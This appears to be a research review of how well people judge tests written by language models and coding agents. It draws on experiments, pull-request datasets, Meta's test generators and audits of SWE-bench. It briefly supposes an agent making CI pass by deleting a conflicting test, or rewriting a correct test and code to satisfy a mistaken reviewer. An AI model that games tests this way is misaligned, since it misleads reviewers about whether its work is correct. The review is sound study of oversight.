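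Fifteen programmers tried three versions of this workflow on three small tasks. Each task had five programs, one right and four wrong. One version showed all five. Another first showed two tests with their expected results and asked whether each should pass. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked the programmer to supply the expected results. The programmers then had to identify the right program, if there was one.

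| Version | Average correctness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 0.40 | 328 seconds |
| Judge two complete tests first | 0.84 | 284 seconds |
| Supply two expected results first | 0.64 | 254 seconds |

The difference between 0.40 and 0.84 was statistically significant, but the other differences, including those in time, were not. Programmers reported less mental effort with either kind of question. Some of the improvement was automatic, because correct answers about the tests removed one or two wrong programs from the list. The experiment therefore shows that the whole workflow helped people choose code, but not how much of the benefit came from thinking about a test and how much came from having a shorter list.

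The programmers' responses to the tests are more relevant here. One function was supposed to accept two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, but the model wrote a test requiring it to accept `"Hello_world"`. Everyone who saw this test rejected it. Fakhoury and colleagues report no case in which a programmer misjudged a complete test. Only about five people worked on each task, and the functions were simple and clearly described, but the contrast with the 49% for postconditions is large.

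Supplying a test's expected result was harder than judging one already filled in. Another function was supposed to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Programmers who saw a test that expected 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] all agreed with it. When the expected result was hidden, half answered 0, and the other half answered 3 because they overlooked that the count starts at 0. Seeing the 0 may have reminded people of the rule, or they may have gone along with a plausible answer. The researchers point out that, in the second case, these programmers might also have approved a wrong test that expected 3.

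This qualifies the advice to work out an expected value before looking at the assertion, because people make mistakes when they do. In TiCoder, a mistaken answer removes every correct program from the list. In code review, a mistake does less harm. A reviewer who works out 3 and then sees 0 in the test can probably settle which value is right by rereading the description, but may never have a reason to reread it after seeing the 0 first.

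Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on hundreds of exercises with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one benchmark, an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, solved 49% of the exercises on its first suggestion. One round of pass-or-fail questions raised that to 68%. The researchers describe the simulated results as an upper limit, since real users sometimes answer wrongly.

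Two further results complicate the case for concrete examples. In the postcondition experiment, programmers did better on assertions that contained an arithmetic equality (odds ratio about 2.1) and somewhat worse on assertions of the form "if this, then that", which fits the idea that simpler statements are easier to judge. But students missed between 23% and 40% of the IntelliTest tests that encoded faults, even though those tests were also concrete. The classes under test were unfamiliar and incompletely documented. A concrete example seems to help mainly when the reader knows the rule and can easily apply it to the input, as with the shop's order of 50.

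### What review would filter out at these rates

The rates from the experiments can be turned into an estimate of what would remain after review, given an assumption about how many assertions were wrong to begin with. Let w be the share of wrong assertions, d the share of the wrong ones that reviewers reject, and a the share of the right ones that they accept. The share of wrong assertions among those accepted is

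w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)a].

Suppose 20 of 100 assertions are wrong. At the rates for postconditions, reviewers accept about 59 of the 80 right assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted assertions are wrong, compared with 20% before review. Reviewers also reject 31 assertions, 21 of which are right. The table adds the rates from the two projects in the 2017 study.

| Source of the rates | Accepted, of 100 | Wrong among accepted | Right among rejected |
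|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions (2026) | 69 | 15% | 68% |
| Math.NET tests (2017) | 70 | 12% | 61% |
| NBitcoin tests (2017) | 69 | 7% | 51% |

Reviewers would accept nearly the same number of assertions in all three cases, but the share of wrong ones among them differs by a factor of two. So companies' acceptance rates can't show how well reviewers filter out wrong tests unless someone also checks which tests were wrong.

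False rejections matter more as wrong assertions become rarer. If only 5 of 100 assertions are wrong, review at the postcondition rates reduces the share of wrong ones among those accepted to about 3.5%, but 91% of the rejected assertions are right. Reviewers who find that nine in ten of their objections are mistaken may stop objecting. An agent might also comply with a mistaken objection by changing a right test, and then the code, to match what the reviewer thought. In real review, however, a rejection usually starts a conversation, and a second look at the request could lead reviewers to accept many of the right assertions they first rejected.

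Adding a second reviewer would help less than multiplying the reviewers' error rates suggests, because people tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of accepting an assertion like the incorrect one for `common`, two reviewers working separately will both accept it 81% of the time.

None of these numbers estimates what happens in practice. The 20% is invented, and nobody in the experiments judged tests by a current coding agent as part of their own work. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and in the postcondition experiment half of the assertions were wrong, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who rarely sees a wrong test. Real reviewers have some advantages, such as knowledge of the project and colleagues they can ask. But they leave some assertions unread, while the rates used here come only from assertions that people judged.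 If reviewers performed at the postcondition rates but read only half of the assertions and accepted the rest, about 18% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, only slightly less than with no review.

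## Field data on tests in pull requests written with coding agents

In the experiments, participants judged tests that researchers had chosen. In ordinary work, reviewers get whatever an agent and its user submit, and often they aren't required to read it. Public repositories now have enough pull requests from agents to show what kinds of test changes they contain and how much visible review those changes get, but not how many of the expected values in the tests are correct.

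### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) describes and uses AIDev's curated subset, which contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). For these pull requests, AIDev also includes review comments, the lines changed in each commit and related issues.

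The subset covers January to July 2025, so it mostly describes agents that newer ones have since replaced. According to the monthly counts in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026), Codex opened about 65% of the pull requests, and all of Codex's date from May or later. AIDev relies on traces such as bot accounts and commit signatures to identify agents' pull requests. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the dataset's creators put the precision of this method at 94%, so about one pull request in 17 may not be an agent's work.

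### More new tests, fewer changes to old ones

Milanese and colleagues assembled their own data, partly because the latest version of AIDev has no pull requests by people for comparison. They collected 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java repositories during the sixteen months to the end of April 2026. They classed 18,375 as agent-supported because these had detectable traces of an agent's involvement, such as a branch name or a co-author entry. They counted the other 95,759 as human-authored, though some probably involved agents that left no trace.

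Across all the repositories, 60.1% of the agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of the human-authored ones changed test code. These similar rates can hide a difference within projects, because the agent-supported pull requests were concentrated in projects where fewer changes touch tests.

| Pull requests that change tests | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 120 of 150 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
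| Project B | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Both projects | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

In each project, agents change tests in a larger share of their pull requests than people do, by ten percentage points. The overall shares are equal only because project B, where test changes are rarer, accounts for half of the agents' pull requests and a quarter of people's.

To avoid this problem, Milanese and colleagues fitted a model that accounted for the size of the change and gave each repository its own baseline and its own difference between agent-supported and human-authored pull requests. The odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported pull requests. For a change of 50 lines in a typical repository, the model predicts that 56.4% of agent-supported pull requests change tests, compared with 43.8% of human-authored ones. A team can't assume its project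 follows this average, because agent-supported pull requests changed tests more often in 272 of the repositories and less often in 114.

Agent-supported pull requests were also more likely than human-authored ones to add tests, and less likely to modify or delete them. The odds ratios were 1.50 to 1.58 for adding tests, 0.70 to 0.76 for modifying them and 0.51 to 0.77 for deleting them. Each range covers three situations: tests that call production code changed in the same pull request, tests that accompany unrelated changes, and pull requests that change only tests. In a typical repository, 100 agent-supported pull requests would include about 7 to 10 more that add a test than 100 human-authored ones, 5 to 8 fewer that modify one, and 1 to 4 fewer that delete one.

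Reviewers of agents' work therefore see more new test code, which has no earlier version to compare it with, and fewer edits to old assertions. The low rate of deletion is mildly reassuring, since an agent can make CI pass by removing a test that conflicts with its code. But the data include only merged pull requests, so they leave out any deletions that reviewers rejected.

An old test may also need a change that nobody makes. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and others in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behavior. For example, if the shop raised its free-delivery threshold from 50 to 60 euros, a test that an 80-euro order ships free would still pass, and nothing in the diff would show the reviewer that the new boundary is untested.

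These findings do not isolate the agents' own habits, because developers may give agents the tasks that call for new tests or instruct them to add tests to every change.

### Tests with an assertion

The tests added in agent-supported pull requests were much like those people added to the same projects. At equal length, they had similar numbers of assertions and called similar numbers of production methods. Milanese and colleagues found a clear difference in only one of the nine features they compared. Tests without an oracle made up 6.4% of those added in agent-supported pull requests, compared with 10.6% in human-authored ones (odds ratio 1.71).

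In this count, a test has an oracle if its own body contains an assertion or a check on a mock, or if it declares that it expects an exception. A test without one fails only if the code crashes. Missing assertions accounted for six of the fifteen silent errors in the Apache projects, so agents may make this mistake less often than people do. However, part of the difference may come from coding style, because human-written tests call helper methods more often (24.8% versus 20.6%) and the count excludes assertions inside helpers.

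A test can have an oracle and still be wrong. The shop's `assert fee(50) == 5` has one by this definition, as does every other fault-encoding test that compares a result with a wrong value. The tool that Milanese and colleagues used analyzes a test's structure without access to the intended behavior. Agents that wrote an assertion in every test would score perfectly, even if they copied every expected value from the code.

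The figures on modified tests have the same limit. When agent-supported pull requests modified an existing test, they added at least one assertion in 23.5% of cases, compared with 19.6% for human-authored ones. An edited assertion counts as one removed and one added, so an agent's change to the shop's old test from `== 0` to `== 5` would count toward the 23.5%.

Modified tests rarely lost their oracles altogether. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in human-authored ones. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of these, tests in agent-supported pull requests lost their oracles far more often than tests in human-authored ones. Milanese and colleagues didn't inspect these cases, and some developers may have moved the checks into helpers.

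### Size, speed and coverage

In AIDev's curated subset, the share of pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Codex accounts for most of the late rise, although Haque and colleagues describe testing as increasingly common across agents. The share of Codex pull requests with test changes rose from 39% in June to 58% in July, while the share for the other four agents together stayed at about 38%. Devin, the only agent with pull requests in January, went from 31% that month to 34% in July.

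The table gives their figures for closed pull requests with and without test changes. The sizes and times are medians. The sizes count every line added or deleted in any commit, so a line rewritten twice counts more than once.

| Agent | Lines changed: no tests / tests | Hours open: no tests / tests | Merged: no tests / tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183 / 1,736 | 1.03 / 4.15 | 70.6% / 72.1% |
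| Codex | 39 / 133 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 86.2% / 85.2% |
| Copilot | 49 / 323 | 5.51 / 24.09 | 53.8% / 56.8% |
| Cursor | 139 / 852 | 0.56 / 7.04 | 75.6% / 71.6% |
| Devin | 78 / 335 | 3.43 / 38.72 | 60.6% / 44.1% |

Pull requests with tests were several times as large as those without, and they stayed open longer for every agent except Codex. Haque and colleagues interpret the longer times as a sign of more human intervention. The pull requests may have spent some of that time waiting, since large changes are easy to postpone.

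For Codex, the median pull request with tests closed after 0.01 hours, or under a minute. Nobody can check 133 changed lines against a request in that time. The user may have read the change before opening the pull request, which would leave no public record, or may not have read it at all.

Codex's pull requests with tests took much longer, a median of 17.9 hours, when they were linked to a GitHub issue (a written bug report or feature request). A linked issue also gives the reviewer a statement of the change's purpose that is separate from the change itself, but only about 13% of the subset had a one-to-one link to an issue. For the others, the request may exist only in the user's conversation with the agent, which a second reviewer may not be able to see.

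A new test file doesn't guarantee that any test runs the new code. In most of the pull requests that Moran and colleagues measured, the agents' tests didn't raise coverage of the changed lines. In Java, they raised it in 23 of the 64 pull requests with test changes. But existing tests already ran every changed line in 27 of those 64, so the agents' tests raised coverage in 23 of the 37 where they could have.

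That explanation applied to few of the Python pull requests. In about three quarters of those where coverage didn't rise, the agent had added tests, but they ran none of the changed lines that weren't already covered. Such tests can't expose a bug in those lines, however carefully a reviewer checks their expected values. Error handling had the weakest coverage in both languages. Tests missed 86% of the new lines inside Java's exception-handling try-catch blocks and 81% of the equivalent lines in Python, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

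There is little sign that people write better tests without agents. In the 95 Java repositories that Milanese and colleagues could build, tests ran about 51% of the new production lines in agent-supported pull requests that changed tests and 48% in human-authored ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Among pull requests that changed only tests, the tests in agent-supported ones covered 44.5% of the classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for human-authored ones, but only 11 repositories had both kinds to compare.

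### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of the pull requests in AIDev's curated subset had no recorded review. Only AI reviewers commented on another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody had approved it, so these figures understate how many changes a person looked at. The figures also predate the fall in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues found by early 2026.

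In repositories that had both agents' and people's pull requests, the same study found that human participation was almost identical, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. The low figure for the whole subset therefore partly reflects which projects use agents, much as the pooled figures on testing did.

The content of human comments differed much more. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, made up 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on people's. Duma and colleagues call this steering and distinguish it from direct human review, which made up 66% of the human comments on agents' pull requests and 94% of those on people's.

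Neither category shows how closely anyone read the code. The researchers sorted comments by their wording and counted anything that wasn't steering or a command to an automated service as direct review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). A comment such as "@copilot fix the test, an order of 50 should ship free" would count as steering, although the person who wrote it did what is needed to catch a test that encodes a fault.

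*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny, or agents needing several instructions to make one correction.

Inside companies, AI tools may do an even larger share of the reviewing. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, cite a study by He and others of one enterprise where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review there, and the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled. Results from one company don't establish that the same has happened wherever developers have adopted agents. A recorded AI review also doesn't show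 that people were absent, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) point out about their own data in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*.

People may also review agents' work less critically as they get used to it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-authored pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the change.

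Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to object to, so more approvals would bring fewer comments even if everyone read as carefully as before. The agents may also have improved during those seven months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

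### No comparison of test and production files

None of these counts separates comments on agents' test files from comments on their production files. Before agents were common, test files drew fewer comments than production files. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for agents' pull requests, so it is unknown whether that gap has since widened or narrowed.

Haider and Zimmermann come closest to measuring how much reviewers comment on test files in agents' pull requests. They sorted 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests written by agents into 12 themes, one of which is "Testing, Assertions & Validation". But the themes don't correspond to file types. A request for a missing test is often attached to a line of production code, and a complaint about a variable's name in a test file probably belongs to a different theme.

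AIDev could supply most of what the comparison needs, and Haque and colleagues have published rules that recognize test files by their names and folders. A researcher would take the pull requests that changed both kinds of file, remove comments by bots and by the pull request's author, and record which files drew a comment from anyone else. Human-authored pull requests from the same repositories would have to come from GitHub. The researcher could then fit a model such as

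log-odds(comment on a file) = α + β₁ · Test + β₂ · Test · Agent + β₃ · Size + β₄ · Position

where α is a separate constant for each pull request, which absorbs anything that makes the whole pull request attract comments. "Test" is 1 for a test file and 0 for a production file, and "Agent" is 1 if an agent wrote the pull request. The last two terms account for the file's length and its place in the list. In people's pull requests, the odds ratio between test and production files is e^β₁, and in agents' it is e^β₁ · e^β₂. If e^β₂ came out below 1, agents' test files would be getting an even smaller share of the attention than people's do.

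Pull requests with no comments can't inform this estimate because they don't show how reviewers divide their attention. They are common and would need a separate count. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Khelifi and others in which the median pull request had no line comments, whether an agent or a person had written it.

Farrag's own data might be a better starting point than AIDev. They include 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, and human-authored pull requests from 1,845 of the same repositories. They cover pull requests opened through September 2026. Farrag found that reviewers mentioned existing code outside the change in at least 6.5% of comments on agents' pull requests. Reviewers sometimes need to know such code to judge a test, for example to compare a mock with the component it replaces.

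Even a good comparison by file type would say little about expected values. The 400 reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed left 10,104 line comments. If 24% were on test files, as in the six GitHub projects that Sun and colleagues studied, and 3% of those concerned an assertion, as on Gerrit, the number of relevant comments would be

10,104 × 0.24 × 0.03 ≈ 73.

Seventy-three comments would take no more than an afternoon to read, but they would be too few to compare agents or projects. They would also show only the doubts that reviewers wrote down. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly says that repository studies in general offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess a change.

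### Why merge rates don't show that anyone checked the tests

People merged 85% of Codex's closed pull requests with tests, but they may not have reviewed the tests. GitHub requires a review before merging only if the project has made it a rule, and many of these pull requests closed within a minute.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the comments, CI results and commits of 717 closed pull requests from AIDev to find the reasons for these decisions. Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed neither feedback that led to a revision nor a correction by the reviewer. This was true of 165 of the 167 merged Codex pull requests. Reviewers visibly contributed to only 15.4% of the merged pull requests, often because of missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions. The 79.1% may include pull requests that reviewers checked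 without commenting or making changes.

Rejections are also hard to interpret. Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% had a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A test that encodes a fault passes on the faulty code, so it doesn't cause the CI failures that lead to many of the technical rejections.

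The effect of careful review on the merge rate would also be small. Let w be the share of pull requests that contain a wrong test, and let r and f be the shares that people merge when all the tests are right and when one is faulty. The overall merge rate is

(1 − w)r + wf.

Suppose 5% of pull requests contain a wrong test and reviewers merge 85% of the others. If reviewers never noticed wrong tests, they would merge 85% overall. If they caught every wrong test and rejected those pull requests, they would merge about 81%. That four-point difference is small compared with the variation between agents, whose merge rates for pull requests with tests range from 44% for Devin to 85% for Codex. If reviewers had the wrong tests corrected before merging, the overall rate could stay at 85%.

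To estimate r and f separately, somebody has to determine which tests were wrong without relying on the merge decision. This can be hard even for people who have agreed on definitions. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had two people label 25 pull requests by whether the evidence of checking matched the change, such as a unit test for a change to a function's logic. Their agreement was 0.154, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The labels covered several levels of testing, from single functions to whole systems, and judging one expected value against a clear written rule should be easier. But many agents' pull requests don't come with such a rule.

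## Records of human approval and later audits of tests

A decision to merge a pull request covers everything in it, so it reveals little about any one test. Meta and OpenAI have published records in which people judged tests individually. Engineers at Meta decided whether to add machine-generated tests to the code of apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and OpenAI paid developers to rate the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents. Later audits of the benchmark's tests, by OpenAI and others, give some idea of what the raters missed. Meta's papers report no such audit of the tests its engineers accepted.

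### Meta's filters and acceptance rates

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that added tests to the existing test files of Meta's Android apps. Engineers saw only the tests that built, passed in each of five runs, and covered at least one line of code that no existing test covered.

The tool discarded every test that failed, because it couldn't tell whether the code had a bug or the test had a wrong expected value. In a trial on 86 test files, 75% of the files got at least one new test that built, but only 57% got one that also passed reliably. For the 18% that got tests that built but none that passed reliably, the tool discarded all of them, including any that had found a bug.

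Meta tried the tool at three "test-a-thons", events devoted to testing, in late 2023.

| Event | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Withdrawn | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December | 42 | 36 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Facebook, December | 280 | 144 | 64 | 11 | 61 |
| Total | 339 | 196 | 69 | 13 | 61 |

Alshahwan and colleagues report that engineers accepted 73% of the tests. This is close to the acceptance rate among tests that engineers either accepted or rejected (196 of 265, or 74%), but engineers accepted 58% of all the tests submitted. The Facebook event was probably the most realistic, because engineers there received the tests without any preparation. They accepted 69% of the tests they decided on. At the December Instagram event, where two of the researchers looked at the tests first, engineers accepted 90%.

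The paper gives reasons only for the five Instagram rejections. Two tests had no assertion, two checked more than one thing, and one covered a trivial method that only returned a stored value. The tests without assertions had passed all three filters, so the engineers who rejected them caught a flaw that the automation missed. None of the five was rejected for having a wrong expected value.

A later tool, ACH, replaced the coverage filter with a stricter one. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACH prompts a language model to plant a privacy fault in the code, producing a mutant, and then to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The test must build, pass consistently and catch a mutant that no existing test catches. Of the 571 tests that ACH generated, 277 added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM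 would have discarded them.

Engineers reviewed 191 of ACH's tests at two events in December 2024 and accepted 140 (73%). They tended to accept tests that covered non-trivial code or a tricky corner case, and to reject tests that added no coverage, covered only trivial code or used an outdated style. They rated only 36% of the tests as possibly or definitely related to privacy, so relevance to privacy mattered less than one might expect. Foster and colleagues don't mention wrong expected values among the reasons for rejection here either.

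### What an acceptance means

Given the shop's faulty delivery function, either tool would discard a correct test of an order of 50 and keep the wrong one, `fee(50) == 5`. ACH's instructions also tell the model that the existing code is "correct", which gives it no reason to question the code. If the planted "fault" happened to repair the function, ACH would offer an engineer the wrong test as protection against a bug.

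A test that requires one exact result and survives the filters is correct if and only if the code is correct for that input. The engineer's approval is therefore the only check on the intended behavior, and to give it, the engineer has to decide whether the existing code is correct.

The share of wrong tests that reach the engineer therefore depends heavily on how faulty the code is. Let s be the share of generated tests that exercise faulty behavior, m the chance that the model expects the faulty result there, and c the chance that it expects the right result where the code is right. Among the tests that pass, the share of wrong ones is

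sm / [sm + (1 − s)c].

If m is 50% and c is 70%, which are invented values, about 1.4% of the surviving tests are wrong when 2% of the generated tests exercise faulty behavior, and about 15% are wrong when 20% do. Meta applied both tools to code already in its apps, where earlier testing and use had probably exposed many faults. An agent's pull request usually contains new code, so its tests may encode faults more often than Meta's did.

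Some of Meta's researchers knew of this danger. Gokkaya, Harman and Sengupta, who worked on TestGen-LLM, had also contributed to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey that warns about generated tests with wrong assertions. But neither the TestGen-LLM paper nor the ACH paper reports checking how many accepted tests had this defect or how many rejected tests were right. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), which also describes testing at Meta, calls an ACH test a "Strong Hardening Test" when an engineer accepts it and adds it to the code. If acceptance makes a test strong, counting strong tests can't show how many were accepted by mistake.

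Acceptance rates also differ between teams, which is another reason not to treat acceptance as a measure of correctness. At the ACH events, Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests, while WhatsApp's accepted 50 of 91. If engineers had rejected only wrong tests, WhatsApp's tests would have been wrong more than four times as often as Messenger's, even though all the tests had passed the same filters. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams simply had different cultures and call the decision to accept a test "inherently subjective".

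Better records could separate these influences. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a research review, recommends recording how many tests people review, revise, run and adopt, along with the time spent and the reasons for rejection at each stage. In an early trial of ACH, engineers accepted 27 of 30 tests, four of them after simple changes. A record of whether any of those changes corrected an expected value would be more informative than the acceptance rate.

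### Asking engineers about the behavior

In more recent work, Meta's researchers ask engineers directly about intent. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests generated for a single code change. Each test must pass on the old code and fail on the new code. A failure may mean that the change has a bug, that the developer changed the behavior deliberately, or that the test is faulty. Language models and a set of rules score each failure to screen out false alarms, and a person then decides whether to contact the change's author. Meta never adds these tests to the code base, so they have no acceptance rate.

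The researchers examined 600 of the failures by hand to learn what false alarms look like. The causes they list include broken mocks and assertions that depend on implementation details, such as how many times one function calls another.

The researchers then messaged 41 engineers to ask whether a change in behavior was intended, such as an expression that used to be true and was now false. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. Becker and colleagues found that engineers could answer such questions much faster than they could assess test code.

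The paper treats the engineers' answers as correct and reports no later check of the changes they called intended. An engineer who had misread a requirement would presumably have called the resulting behavior intended. The method also needs an older version that already behaves correctly, so it couldn't help with a new function like the shop's.

### How developers rated the tests in SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, an agent must change the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects to resolve a bug report or feature request. Hidden tests from the pull request that originally resolved the issue determine whether the agent succeeded. A developer usually wrote these tests to accompany a particular fix, so a valid solution can fail them.

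OpenAI looked for such flaws before using the benchmark to evaluate its models. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience rated 1,699 problems. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully rated, and they received detailed feedback. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

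Three developers separately scored each problem from 0 to 3 for how seriously its tests might reject valid solutions, and on a similar scale for how unclear the request was. OpenAI removed any problem that at least one developer scored 2 or 3 on either scale. This removed 68.3% of the problems. At least one developer gave the tests a 2 or 3 in 61.1% of all the problems rated. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining problems for SWE-bench Verified.

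In one of the flawed problems, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The project's developers made the function warn that the setting was deprecated, and their test required the exact wording of the warning. They had chosen that wording in a discussion that the agent couldn't see. The test was reasonable for the project, but nobody could have derived the required wording from the request.

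The raters had far better conditions than most code reviewers. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) cites an estimate that rating a problem of this kind takes about one person-hour and 100 dollars. People in the experiments described earlier spent about two minutes on each test.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

OpenAI's announcement omits the raters' agreement rate, but OpenAI published the individual ratings. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reduces them to "adequate" and "inadequate" and uses only the problems on which all three raters agreed. The paper's counts imply the following division.

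| Ratings of a problem's tests | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three adequate | 660 | 39% |
| All three inadequate | 321 | 19% |
| Split | 718 | 42% |

When three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees. The chance that two raters of the same problem agreed was therefore

(981 + 718/3) / 1,699 ≈ 0.72,

where 981 is the number of unanimous cases. Two raters who answered at random, but called tests inadequate as often as these did, would agree between 50% and 56% of the time, depending on which way the split votes went. Corrected for chance, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Trained developers with written criteria thus often disagreed about whether a test was fair. Some of the disagreement may reflect unclear requests, since a rater can't decide whether a test goes beyond a request without deciding what the request means.

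Unanimous ratings weren't always right either. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports a second check in which two of its researchers removed 148, or 22%, of the problems whose tests all three raters had called adequate. In most of these, the test required an exact error message that the request didn't contain. One Django test, for example, required the exact wording of a message that "twelve" is not a valid integer. The 148 also include any cases on which the two researchers couldn't agree. OpenAI's rule of acting on a single objection couldn't catch an error that all three raters missed.

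Two people rated each problem in *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark in seven other programming languages. The researchers found the same mistake in these ratings and removed 384 problems from the set.

Language models made a similar mistake on another Django problem, and their reasoning may explain it. One model judged the test fair because it required the same warning text as the developers' fix. But the developers had written both, so the match was no evidence that the request called for that text. Two coding agents searched the project, found other tests that checked exact warnings, and concluded that the wording was intended. A Django maintainer might well agree with them, because a project can reasonably require exact wording in its own messages. The 22% is therefore the share of tests that go beyond the request, many of which may be good tests for the project.

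### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score at 80.9%. OpenAI examined whether the tests caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised.

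The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One test for the code checker Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the request, so any solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked behavior that the request didn't include. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested all three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

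These tests had therefore got past the developers who merged them and three trained raters. OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, and tests that reject valid solutions cause such failures, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are also flawed.

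OpenAI has an interest in the result, since unfair tests lower its models' scores, but anyone can check the examples it published.

Few of these flaws resemble the shop's wrong test, which contradicts the request. A narrow or wide test demands something the request doesn't ask for. In an ordinary project, it is more likely to cause a false alarm later than to hide a bug. But OpenAI's way of selecting problems would also pick out tests that encode a fault. If the benchmark contained the shop's request and the assertion `fee(50) == 5`, every correct solution would fail, and the problem would probably end up among the 138. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the tests contradicted the request.

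### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Neither of OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench was well suited to finding tests that are too weak. In 2024, raters scored only whether tests rejected valid solutions, though they could mention other problems in a free-form field. In 2026, OpenAI selected problems that the model often failed, which made the sample less likely to include weak tests because they make problems easier to pass.

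Other researchers found weak tests by writing or generating stronger ones. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified, about 5% of the benchmark, whose tests were insufficient. Agents had produced 584 solutions that passed the original tests for these problems, and the added tests showed that 92 (16%) were wrong. The 5% figure is a minimum, because the method finds a weak test only if one of the added tests exposes it.

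*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identifies one reason incorrect solutions can pass. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a solution can break something those files don't cover. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, where a complete fix to the `escape` function also had to fix `urlize`, which processes web addresses. The developers tested only `escape`, so a solution that didn't fix `urlize` passed.

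*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of weak tests. Some never run the code that a solution affects, which a coverage report could reveal, and others run it but accept behavior that is only superficially correct.

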